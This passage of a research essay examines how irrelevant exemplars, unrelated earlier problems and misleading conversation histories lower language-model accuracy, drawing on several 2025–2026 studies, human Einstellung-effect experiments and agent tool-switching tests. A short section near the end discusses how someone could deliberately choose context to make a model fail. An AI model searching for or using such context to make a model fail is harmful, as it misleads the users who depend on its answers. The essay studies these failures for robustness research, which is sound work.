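Length may explain part of this. The reasoning in an exemplar averaged 6,142 tokens for AIME and 2,994 for GPQA, and the software allowed at most about 32,000 tokens. If that limit covered both the prompt and the response, as such limits usually do, three AIME exemplars would have left only about 11,000 tokens for the model's response. The experiment had no control that used a different kind of text of the same length.

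Wang and colleagues separate two points at which exemplars can do harm. If $x$ is the target question, $D$ the exemplars, $z$ the model's reasoning and $y$ its answer, then

$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

The exemplars affect both the reasoning and the choice of answer that follows. When the experimenters removed the exemplars after the model had reasoned but before it answered, which takes $D$ out of the last term, accuracy rose a little but stayed below the zero-shot baseline. Some of the harm must therefore occur during the reasoning.

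They describe two ways in which this happens. In one, similar wording leads the model to treat the target question as the same problem as the exemplar. In an organic chemistry case, the exemplar followed a chain of reactions from an alkene to a dihalide, an alkyne, a ketone and a carboxylic acid. The target question also had a chain, from compound A to compound E, but the model had to identify a compound from spectroscopic measurements and the reactions involved. The model classified one reagent, hydrogen cyanide (HCN), as a nucleophile, which attacks electron-poor atoms, and inferred that A must be an alkyl halide that would turn into a nitrile. But the infrared data indicated a carbonyl group (carbon double-bonded to oxygen), and HCN adds to such a group instead of replacing a halogen. The model also did not account for what a diazotization step implied about the structure.

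In the other kind of failure, the exemplar contains a useful method and the model uses only part of it. A physics exemplar showed how to calculate the distance an unstable particle travels by finding its lifetime at rest, lengthening it to allow for the particle's speed, and multiplying by the speed. The target question needed the same three steps, but the model skipped the second and got too short a distance.

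These selected cases don't show how often this happens, and one of them is doubtful. It involves a question about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a mistake copied from the exemplar. The digits total 36 and the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11, so each sum must be 18.

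A genetics exemplar shares little wording with a question about acids and contains no method that a model could carry over, so neither failure should be common when the exemplar and the question are on different subjects. The results are better evidence that long exemplars can do harm even when they are relevant.

### Shorter reasoning after an unrelated problem

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested something closer to an irrelevant exemplar. They gave reasoning models a problem either by itself or as the second turn of a conversation that had begun with a different, independent problem. The table gives the results on GPQA Diamond, averaged over two runs:

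| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, second turn | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% | 83.8% | 12,364 | 4,722 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% | 78.5% | 3,638 | 1,353 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% | 72.5% | 10,762 | 4,476 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% | 88.7% | 12,927 | 3,334 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% | 73.2% | 11,121 | 4,669 |

All five models reasoned 58% to 74% less after another problem and lost 4.4 points of accuracy on average. Gemini cut its reasoning the most and lost the least accuracy, so much of what it left out must have been unnecessary. On 400 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, the losses ranged from 0.3 to 7.5 points. Kimi reasoned slightly longer on these problems, but its accuracy still fell by two points.

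The models mostly cut back on checking. On a set of easier mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B reached its first candidate answer after 574 tokens when a problem appeared alone and after 533 when it came second. The reasoning after that point shrank by 40%, from 4,115 tokens to 2,484.

To test whether the added text caused this directly, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model stopped within 64 tokens 21% of the time with no Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. The reasoning up to that point was the same, so the difference came from the prompt. The model also gave identical partial solutions its highest confidence rating more often when unrelated text was present.

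The subject of the text hardly mattered. Long extracts from Shakespeare lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on the Olympiad problems from 73.8% to 64.0%, and mathematical lemmas with proofs lowered it to 63.5%. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8% with Shakespeare and to 68.0% with the lemmas.

Shorter reasoning can't be the only cause of the losses, however. The experimenters trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on problems preceded by irrelevant text. This restored its reasoning after a long unrelated conversation to nearly its usual length (2,606 tokens, compared with 2,869), but the conversation still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 89.8%. Before the training, the same conversation had lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 89.1%.

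These results are compatible with the finding that answers flip less often at higher reasoning effort, because reasoning can reduce flips and still leave a model doing worse than with a clean prompt.

### When a model answers the exemplar instead

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* observed this fall in one setting, with Ministral-3-8B-Instruct answering 200 competition problems from the MATH500 benchmark. The model scored 87.5% with no exemplars, 68.1% with three random ones and 26.5% with three retrieved ones, so random exemplars alone lowered its score by 19.4 points. All the exemplars were correct solutions that the model itself had written.

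Besides differing in similarity, the retrieved exemplars were harder than the random ones and had longer solutions, because they came from problems that the model had solved on only some attempts. Prompts averaged 11,112 tokens with three retrieved exemplars and 3,859 with three random ones. With a single retrieved exemplar, the prompt averaged 3,807 tokens and accuracy was 68.5%. This suggests that prompt length caused the harm, but using one exemplar instead of three also left fewer other problems for the model to confuse with the target.

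With three retrieved exemplars, 64.3% of responses answered one of the exemplars' questions instead of the target question, which accounted for about seven-eighths of all errors. The rate was about 15% with three random exemplars or a single retrieved exemplar. Accuracy therefore collapsed mostly because the model failed to recognise which problem to solve. Anthropic's advice to put tags around exemplars addresses this kind of error, but the experiment did not test it.

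Other models and tasks show nothing similar. The table gives scores in per cent for the four settings that the study examined in detail. IFBench tests whether a model follows unusual instructions, and MiddleMatch asks for the name between two others in a list. The last column, "lessons", replaces the exemplars with short pieces of advice that the model extracted from its earlier attempts:

| Setting | No exemplars | Three random | Three retrieved | Lessons |
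|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, MATH500 | 87.5 | 68.1 | 26.5 | 88.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, MATH500 | 67.7 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, IFBench | 39.8 | 34.6 | 37.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MiddleMatch | 31.3 | 46.1 | 44.0 | 37.7 |

One condition of a separate test used irrelevant exemplars drawn from unrelated mathematics problems. These match the target question in subject, task and format, and are irrelevant only in that they need a different solution. The experimenters compared these with a "gold" exemplar, a reworded version of the target question with the same underlying solution. The gold exemplar produced much higher accuracy than irrelevant exemplars or none, which is unsurprising because it gives away the method.

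The experimenters then lengthened the gold prompt, either by repeating the gold exemplar or by adding unrelated ones. Both additions helped at first, but as the prompt grew, accuracy eventually fell below the zero-shot baseline in both cases. A few unrelated exemplars can therefore be harmless or useful beside a good one, but adding too much text lowers accuracy even when the text only repeats the good exemplar.

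### Leaving exemplars out, or showing only the format

Removing the exemplars has no downside and shortens the prompt. It would have raised Ministral's MATH500 score by at least 19 points. The equivalent in a conversation is to start a new one, but that also discards anything useful from the old one.

Asking the model to try harder while the irrelevant text stays in place is less reliable. When Rodionov and colleagues put Shakespeare before the Olympiad problems, a prompt demanding maximum effort raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy by 3.9 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 2.7, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 2.2. They also told the models to recheck their work at the end of their reasoning. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when Shakespeare stayed in the prompt and to 71.8% when they removed it for the check, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone.

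Leaving out exemplars causes problems when a model doesn't give its answer in the required form. Without exemplars, Gemma-4-E4B scored only 67.7% on MATH500, partly because it often ignored the instruction to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`. Adding three exemplars raised the score to 77.9%, perhaps by showing the box in use. Using another model to extract answers from the failed responses raised it from 67.7% to 91.1%, more than twice the gain from adding exemplars.

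Exemplars that show only the format are a compromise for such cases. A few very easy questions with correctly formatted answers take little space and are unlikely to contain mistakes. Showing the format has no benefit when the software compares only the probabilities of the answer letters, as in the MMLU experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues. These exemplars can also teach an unwanted habit. For example, short commonsense solutions placed before MultiArith questions seemed to stop the model from writing out its arithmetic.

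### Choosing exemplars by their effect

Similarity is a poor guide to whether an exemplar helps. Removing exemplars one at a time instead measures each one's usefulness, as Qiu and colleagues define it. For 32 exemplars and 200 questions with known answers, this takes 33 × 200 = 6,600 responses, including a run with the full set. After a harmful exemplar is removed, the rest need to be measured again. An exemplar that changes accuracy by one percentage point would shift the number of correct answers by only two out of 200, too few to distinguish from noise.

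*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* compared automatic methods that rewrote instructions or collected lessons, then kept whichever prompt scored best on a validation set. One method raised Qwen3-8B's validation score on IFBench by more than 20 points but its score on new questions by only 0.6 points. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the best automatic method significantly outperformed the better of two simple baselines, a step-by-step prompt and random exemplars, in only five. The results don't include selection by measured usefulness, but that method could overfit in the same way, so it needs a separate set of questions for the final check.

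### Extracting a lesson before answering

A model can also turn an exemplar into general advice and then solve the target question without seeing the exemplar's solution. In Wang and colleagues' version, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), the model compares the two questions, lists the techniques from the exemplar's solution that might apply to the target question, and reasons with only that list as guidance. I2S+ adds repeated rounds in which the model criticises and revises its reasoning.

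The fairest comparison is with a method that spends similar effort and uses no exemplars. Wang and colleagues used majority voting, in which the model answers the question several times and the most frequent answer wins. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model and benchmark | One direct answer | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
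| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

I2S scored higher than a single direct answer in every row, and it raised GPT-4.1's AIME score from 34% to 48%. But on GPQA it scored only 0.1 or 0.2 points higher than a vote among three answers, and I2S+ scored lower than a vote among 32 in four of the six rows. Most of the gain could therefore come from the extra computation rather than the exemplar. The I2S+ scores are also slightly inflated, because each is the best of up to three rounds of revision, and the best round differed between models. On open-ended general questions, I2S+ lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by two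 points.

Collecting lessons in advance avoids most of the extra computation at answering time, but it requires a set of solved problems and many trial runs. In the context-engineering study, lessons prevented Ministral's collapse on MATH500. But where exemplars helped, lessons lost much of the benefit: Qwen3-8B scored 37.7% on MiddleMatch with lessons and 46.1% with random exemplars. Neither study extracted lessons from another subject's problems. A model that compared the pea-plant problem with the acid question might correctly conclude that nothing carries over, and the procedure would then have the same effect as deleting the exemplar but use more computation.

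### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding leaves the prompt alone and changes how the software picks tokens. It runs the model on two versions of the prompt and favours tokens that one version makes more likely than the other. To reduce an exemplar's influence, the software could score each token $y$ as

$$(1+\alpha)\log P(y \mid x) - \alpha \log P(y \mid D, x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In the earlier illustration, the acid question alone gave C a probability of 0.45 and B 0.30, and the genetics exemplar changed these to 0.35 and 0.40. With $\alpha = 1$, C gets a relative weight of 0.45²/0.35 ≈ 0.58 and B gets 0.30²/0.40 ≈ 0.23, so the right answer wins clearly. But C had already won in the run without the exemplar. If someone knows that the exemplar is irrelevant, that run alone is enough and costs half as much.

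Published methods often try to make a model rely more on its context, not less. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) describes a method that ties a model's final answer more closely to its written reasoning by contrasting that answer with the one the question alone would produce. The paper warns that this can amplify wrong reasoning and suppress useful information from the question. Applied to an irrelevant exemplar, the method would increase the exemplar's influence. It also requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. No published test appears to have used contrastive decoding against irrelevant exemplars.

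### When a description can replace exemplars

Repeating the task description next to the question recovered most of the losses in the NatWest experiment, which suggests that a good description can do much of the work of exemplars. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, put a number on this. If a prompt with a description and *n* exemplars produces the same error as one with *n\** exemplars and no description, the description is worth

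$$\text{ESS}_n = n^* - n$$

exemplars. ESS stands for effective sample size.

Its value depends on how specific the description is and how likely it is to be about the right task. Nguyen and colleagues worked this out for an ideal Bayesian predictor on problems where the task is a list of *d* unknown numbers. Suppose that little is known about the task beforehand and the description has precision *c*, which is higher the more exactly it pins those numbers down. Before any exemplars, the description is worth about

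$$c + d + 1 \;\text{ if it is certainly right,} \qquad p^2 d \;\text{ if it is right with probability } p < 1$$

With *c* = 100 and *d* = 5, a description that certainly belongs to the task is worth about 106 exemplars. If there is a 10% chance that it belongs to another task, its value drops to about 4 exemplars (0.9² × 5), and greater precision doesn't help. Exemplars can restore much of the value by showing whether the description fits, but a few aren't enough. The description's value dips as the first exemplars are added, and is about 84 when the prompt already contains 100.

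They also tested language models on a simpler task, predicting the next number in a series. A typical description stated that the mean of the series came from a normal distribution centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 30. For the most specific descriptions, the ideal value was 34.6 exemplars. No model reached a third of that without reasoning, but GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B matched it with reasoning. When the prompt said that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, the ideal value fell to 5.0. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 reached this with reasoning, but only about 1 without it.

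These are synthetic number tasks, so the exact values don't carry over to chemistry questions, but the results suggest how to write a template for many subjects. "Choose one option and reply with its letter" is specific and fits every multiple-choice question, unlike "Answer this genetics question", which would be wrong for a question about acids. Such a short instruction can still fail if the model doesn't follow it, as when Gemma-4-E4B often failed to box its answers.

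## Whether this sensitivity counts as brittleness

A model is brittle if its answer changes because of a change in the prompt that gives no reason for a new answer. If the acid question asks about 0.001 mol/L instead of 0.01, the answer should change from 2 to 3, so that change is not brittleness. Adding the pea-plant problem seems different. The argument that it exposes brittleness has three premises:

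1. The pea-plant exemplar contains no information about the right answer to the acid question.
2. A competent answerer's reply depends only on information that bears on the question.
3. The model's reply changes when someone adds the exemplar.
4. Therefore, the model is brittle.

Each premise needs qualifying. The argument then works against particular answers from particular models, but not against language models in general.

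### What an unrelated exemplar can reveal

An exemplar from another subject can still indicate how to answer, including the format and the level of difficulty. The school answer to the acid question is a pH of 2, but a more exact calculation that allows for the attraction between ions gives about 2.04. If the question had no answer options, a model could sensibly reply "2" after a school genetics problem and "2.04" after a graduate-level one.

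Earlier problems can also suggest what the user wants. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,050 questions with an earlier conversation designed to mislead a model. In one conversation, the task is to make 24 from four numbers, and all the earlier solutions use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The final numbers are 4, 1, 1 and 1, which need a factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). Gemini 3 Flash Preview found this solution without the conversation but missed it with the conversation. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure, but the usual rules allow only those four operations, so the earlier solutions are some evidence that the user is following those rules.

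This kind of information justifies only some changes. When the acid question lists four options and asks for a letter, the exemplar's format and difficulty give no reason to prefer B to C. In another puzzle, with the numbers 0, 2, 2 and 8, the model wrote after the conversation that (8 × (2 + 2)) − 0 = 24, but the left side is 32, so the answer is wrong whatever the puzzle's rules.

A medical test in the same benchmark better separates the effect of information from the effect of its delivery. The earlier conversation established that epinephrine was unsafe for one child with a rare condition, and the final question was about a healthy child in anaphylactic shock, for whom epinephrine is the right treatment. The user was polite in one version of the conversation and in another abused the model for having recommended the drug. Over 150 such questions, Gemini's correctness score was 92.3% with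 no history, 91.1% with the polite version and 66.4% with the abusive one. The insults gave no medical reason to withhold the drug from another child, so the drop in Gemini's score with the abusive version is brittleness by the definition above. The effect isn't universal, since the overall score of another model, Qwen3-30B, rose from 87.2% to 90.3% with the abusive history.

### Methods that people carry over

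People also let earlier problems influence how they solve new ones. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water, and called it the Einstellung effect, from a German word for an attitude or setting. The solver has three jars of known size and must measure out a target amount. These examples come from the list in Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012), in *Mind the Trap*:

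| Problem | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | Long method, B − A − 2C | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Critical | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C = 18 |
| Extinction | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 (wrong) | A − C = 6 |

The practice problems teach the long method. A critical problem then tests whether people notice the short one, and an extinction problem, which the long method can't solve, tests whether they can abandon it. In one of Luchins's tests with schoolchildren, 58% failed the extinction problem under ordinary conditions and 97% under time pressure. According to *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, many of his participants called the extinction problem insoluble, although people who had skipped the practice solved it easily.

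Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, varied the amount of practice among 81 students. The table gives the share of students in each group, in per cent:

| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both critical problems | 76 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 43 |
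| Short method on two later critical problems | 95 | 89 | 73 | 60 | 38 | 29 |

These results contradict Luchins's report that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. The groups with practice averaged only 12 students, so the individual percentages are imprecise, but the overall trend is clear. On the first two critical problems, 79 of the 81 students got both answers right, so the habit made them less efficient but rarely led to wrong answers. It caused many wrong answers only when the long method stopped working.

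If competent people behave like this, the second premise doesn't describe them accurately, but it can still serve as a standard. A student who can't see that 14 − 8 = 6 after 40 practice problems has also failed to respond to the question, and it would be fair to call the student brittle. Some persistence is reasonable, because a practised method saves time. Students given only one practice problem took 32 seconds to solve it, while students given 40 took 18 seconds on the last one. But saving time doesn't justify all of the persistence. Greenberg and colleagues told volunteers to find the shortest route through a word maze, and before any training the volunteers still scored about 3 out of 6 on a scale of persistence with the long route.

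The comparison with people solving water-jar problems also fits poorly when a genetics problem precedes an acid question. The water-jar problems are all of one kind, and the practised method at least looks applicable. The pea-plant problem contains no method for finding a pH, so a habit of reusing good methods can't explain a changed answer. The water-jar case is more like the experiment in which ten exemplars with the right formula led GPT-5.2 to estimate answers from the exemplars' numbers.

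Tests of the Einstellung effect in language models have given mixed results. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can cancel the 7s, and sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, where no number cancels. They tested two Llama models and GPT-4o on six problems of one kind, with or without problems of the other kind first. The earlier problems raised accuracy in eight of 12 comparisons and lowered it in one. The number of steps in correct solutions never changed, so there was no sign that the models carried over a method from the earlier problems.

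This is weak evidence, since each problem is worth 17 percentage points. Three of the 12 answers in the published answer key are also wrong. For example, it gives 15 as the solution to 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, but the correct answer is 19. The highest scores, four out of six on the problems with a shortcut and five out of six on the others, are what a perfect solver would get with that key.

*MemTrapBench* found a large effect in conversations designed to produce one. On 350 questions where an earlier strategy no longer worked well, including the full conversation lowered Gemini's score from 71.0% to 44.4% and Qwen's from 63.2% to 50.9%. Models can therefore get stuck on a method, but a few ordinary exemplars don't necessarily cause this.

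### Changes that the exemplar did not cause

The third premise assumes that the exemplar caused the change. A model that picks its tokens at random can give two different answers to the same prompt. If its chance of being right is *p*, the chance that exactly one of two attempts is right is

$$2p(1-p)$$

For *p* = 0.9 this is 18%, so comparing one answer given with the exemplar to one given without it would show many flips even if the exemplar had no effect. The comparison therefore needs repeated attempts and a correction for noise. Zhang and colleagues used both and still found large changes. Extraction failures account for much of the 73% loss in the NatWest experiment, but not for the losses in tests where the software allowed only valid letters.

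An unreadable answer can still count as brittleness, because the model's output has changed without a good reason even though its knowledge has not. Anyone who calls a model brittle should therefore state what changed.

A score that combines several qualities doesn't show how much of a drop comes from wrong answers. *MemTrapBench* averages correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. In one set of questions about changes of task, a misleading history lowered that average by 61 points. Correctness fell by 52 points when GPT-5.2 judged the answers, but by only 30 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. A 30-point drop is still serious, but it is about half the drop in the average.

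### Whether robustness comes with competence

A more hopeful view is that brittleness mostly disappears as models master a task. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* supports this with tests of nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film-review sentiment to GPQA. The experimenters asked each question in 24 ways, combining two wordings, two or four exemplars, two settings for randomness, and three levels of noise (none, odd characters in place of spaces, or random strings at both ends of the prompt). A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

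High accuracy produces some agreement by itself, but not this much. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would answer all 24 versions correctly on

$$0.97^{24} \approx 48\%$$

of questions. On the film reviews, where the models scored 95% to 97%, their answers agreed on 81% to 94% of questions. Most errors must therefore have fallen on the same few reviews. Even so, 6% to 19% of these easy reviews received more than one answer.

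The study varied the number of exemplars but not their relevance, and it didn't test closed models or deliberately misleading context. A model can also score well on its measure by being consistently wrong. In a separate benchmark that the paper analyses, which measures robustness differently, the least accurate of 14 models on a set of financial questions (4%) had the highest robustness score (63%). Models with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. On a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of questions and gpt-oss-20b on 56%.

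This view is harder to reconcile with the finding that some training stages raise both accuracy and instability, as in Gemma-4-12B. The results probably differ because the training results compare versions of one model on the same task, while much of the correlation in the robustness study comes from comparing easy tasks with hard ones. Average accuracy in that study ranged from 97% on film reviews to 45% on GPQA.

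A near-perfect score is therefore good evidence that a model will handle small, harmless changes on that task, but a rise from 60% to 80% is not. Accuracy is in that range on many of the questions people want a strong model for.

### Accidental and deliberate context

Most experiments on irrelevant exemplars study accidental irrelevance, where the text is in the prompt for reasons unrelated to its effect, such as a shared template or an earlier conversation. Random exemplars can't show how much harm someone could do by deliberately choosing context to cause errors.

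Let $\ell(c)$ be the amount by which context *c* lowers a model's chance of answering a question correctly. Tests with random context estimate the average of $\ell(c)$, while a person who wants the model to fail looks for its maximum. Suppose one context in a thousand lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0 and the others do nothing. Then

$$\text{average loss} = \frac{0.9}{1000} = 0.0009 \qquad\qquad \text{maximum loss} = 0.9$$

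The average loss is too small for a benchmark of ordinary size to detect, but somebody who found the one bad context could use it every time. Small samples can miss even common problems. If a tester tries ten random contexts and none does harm, up to 26% of all contexts could still be harmful at the 95% confidence level, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

WTD doesn't fill this gap, because a question that one passage ruined and nine left alone would show only a small average loss.

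*MemTrapBench* found a large difference between harmless and misleading histories. On its questions about changes of task, the average score was 92.3% with no history, 94.4% with a harmless history and 31.1% with a misleading one. In one misleading history, the user insisted on a strict template for a safety-critical system, then asked for a battery voltage as a plain number for a quick check. The model returned the whole template. A quarter of the misleading history was enough to lower the score to 36.0%, so length was not the main cause. These histories were related to the final question, so they don't show how much harm a deliberately chosen but unrelated exemplar could do.

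### Benchmark scores and long histories

A benchmark score is an average over questions, usually with one fixed prompt, so it is a fair guide to how often a model will be right under similar conditions. It doesn't show whether a particular answer would stay the same with another prompt, or that nobody could make the model fail. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should also measure instability and the worst losses on individual questions. Those measurements would catch more accidental failures, but finding the failures someone could cause deliberately requires searching for context that harms the model's performance.

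Systems that keep long histories face both problems more often. A chatbot with a memory or a multi-step agent has a new context at every turn, so it becomes likely to encounter a rare harmful one over time. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a harmful change, the chance of completing 100 steps without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. Real steps share a history, so their errors are not independent, and an agent may notice and correct some of them. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a single changed decision can trigger an irreversible action or affect every later step.

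Storing less of the history doesn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues tested four memory systems that compress or select earlier material. Gemini averaged 85.2% across the benchmark with no history, 60.7% with the full history, and between 54.7% and 71.2% with the memory systems. The benchmark contains only histories meant to mislead, so it doesn't measure the benefits of memory.

An agent can also fail by not changing its behavior when it has a reason to. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave four models three groups of interchangeable tools for scheduling tasks. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group changed without notice. After one change to a group that had never been reliable before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did not call that group on 57% of turns, MiMo-V2.5 on 39%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 34% and GPT-5.5 on 13%. GPT-5.5 did better partly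 because it kept calling several groups at once. The old tools had been useful and their failures were evidence of a change, so the study tested persistence rather than the effect of irrelevant exemplars.

Warnings help some models, as they helped Luchins's participants, over half of whom switched to the simplest method after he told them "Don't be blind". Ye told the agents to reuse the last successful tool and switch after a failure. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek never left out the reliable tools after changes to a new group, but Gemini still did so on 52% of turns and MiMo on 44%. In *MemTrapBench*, a prompt about the risks of relying on memory raised Gemini's score with the full history by 11.8 points and Qwen's by 4.2, less than half of what each had lost.
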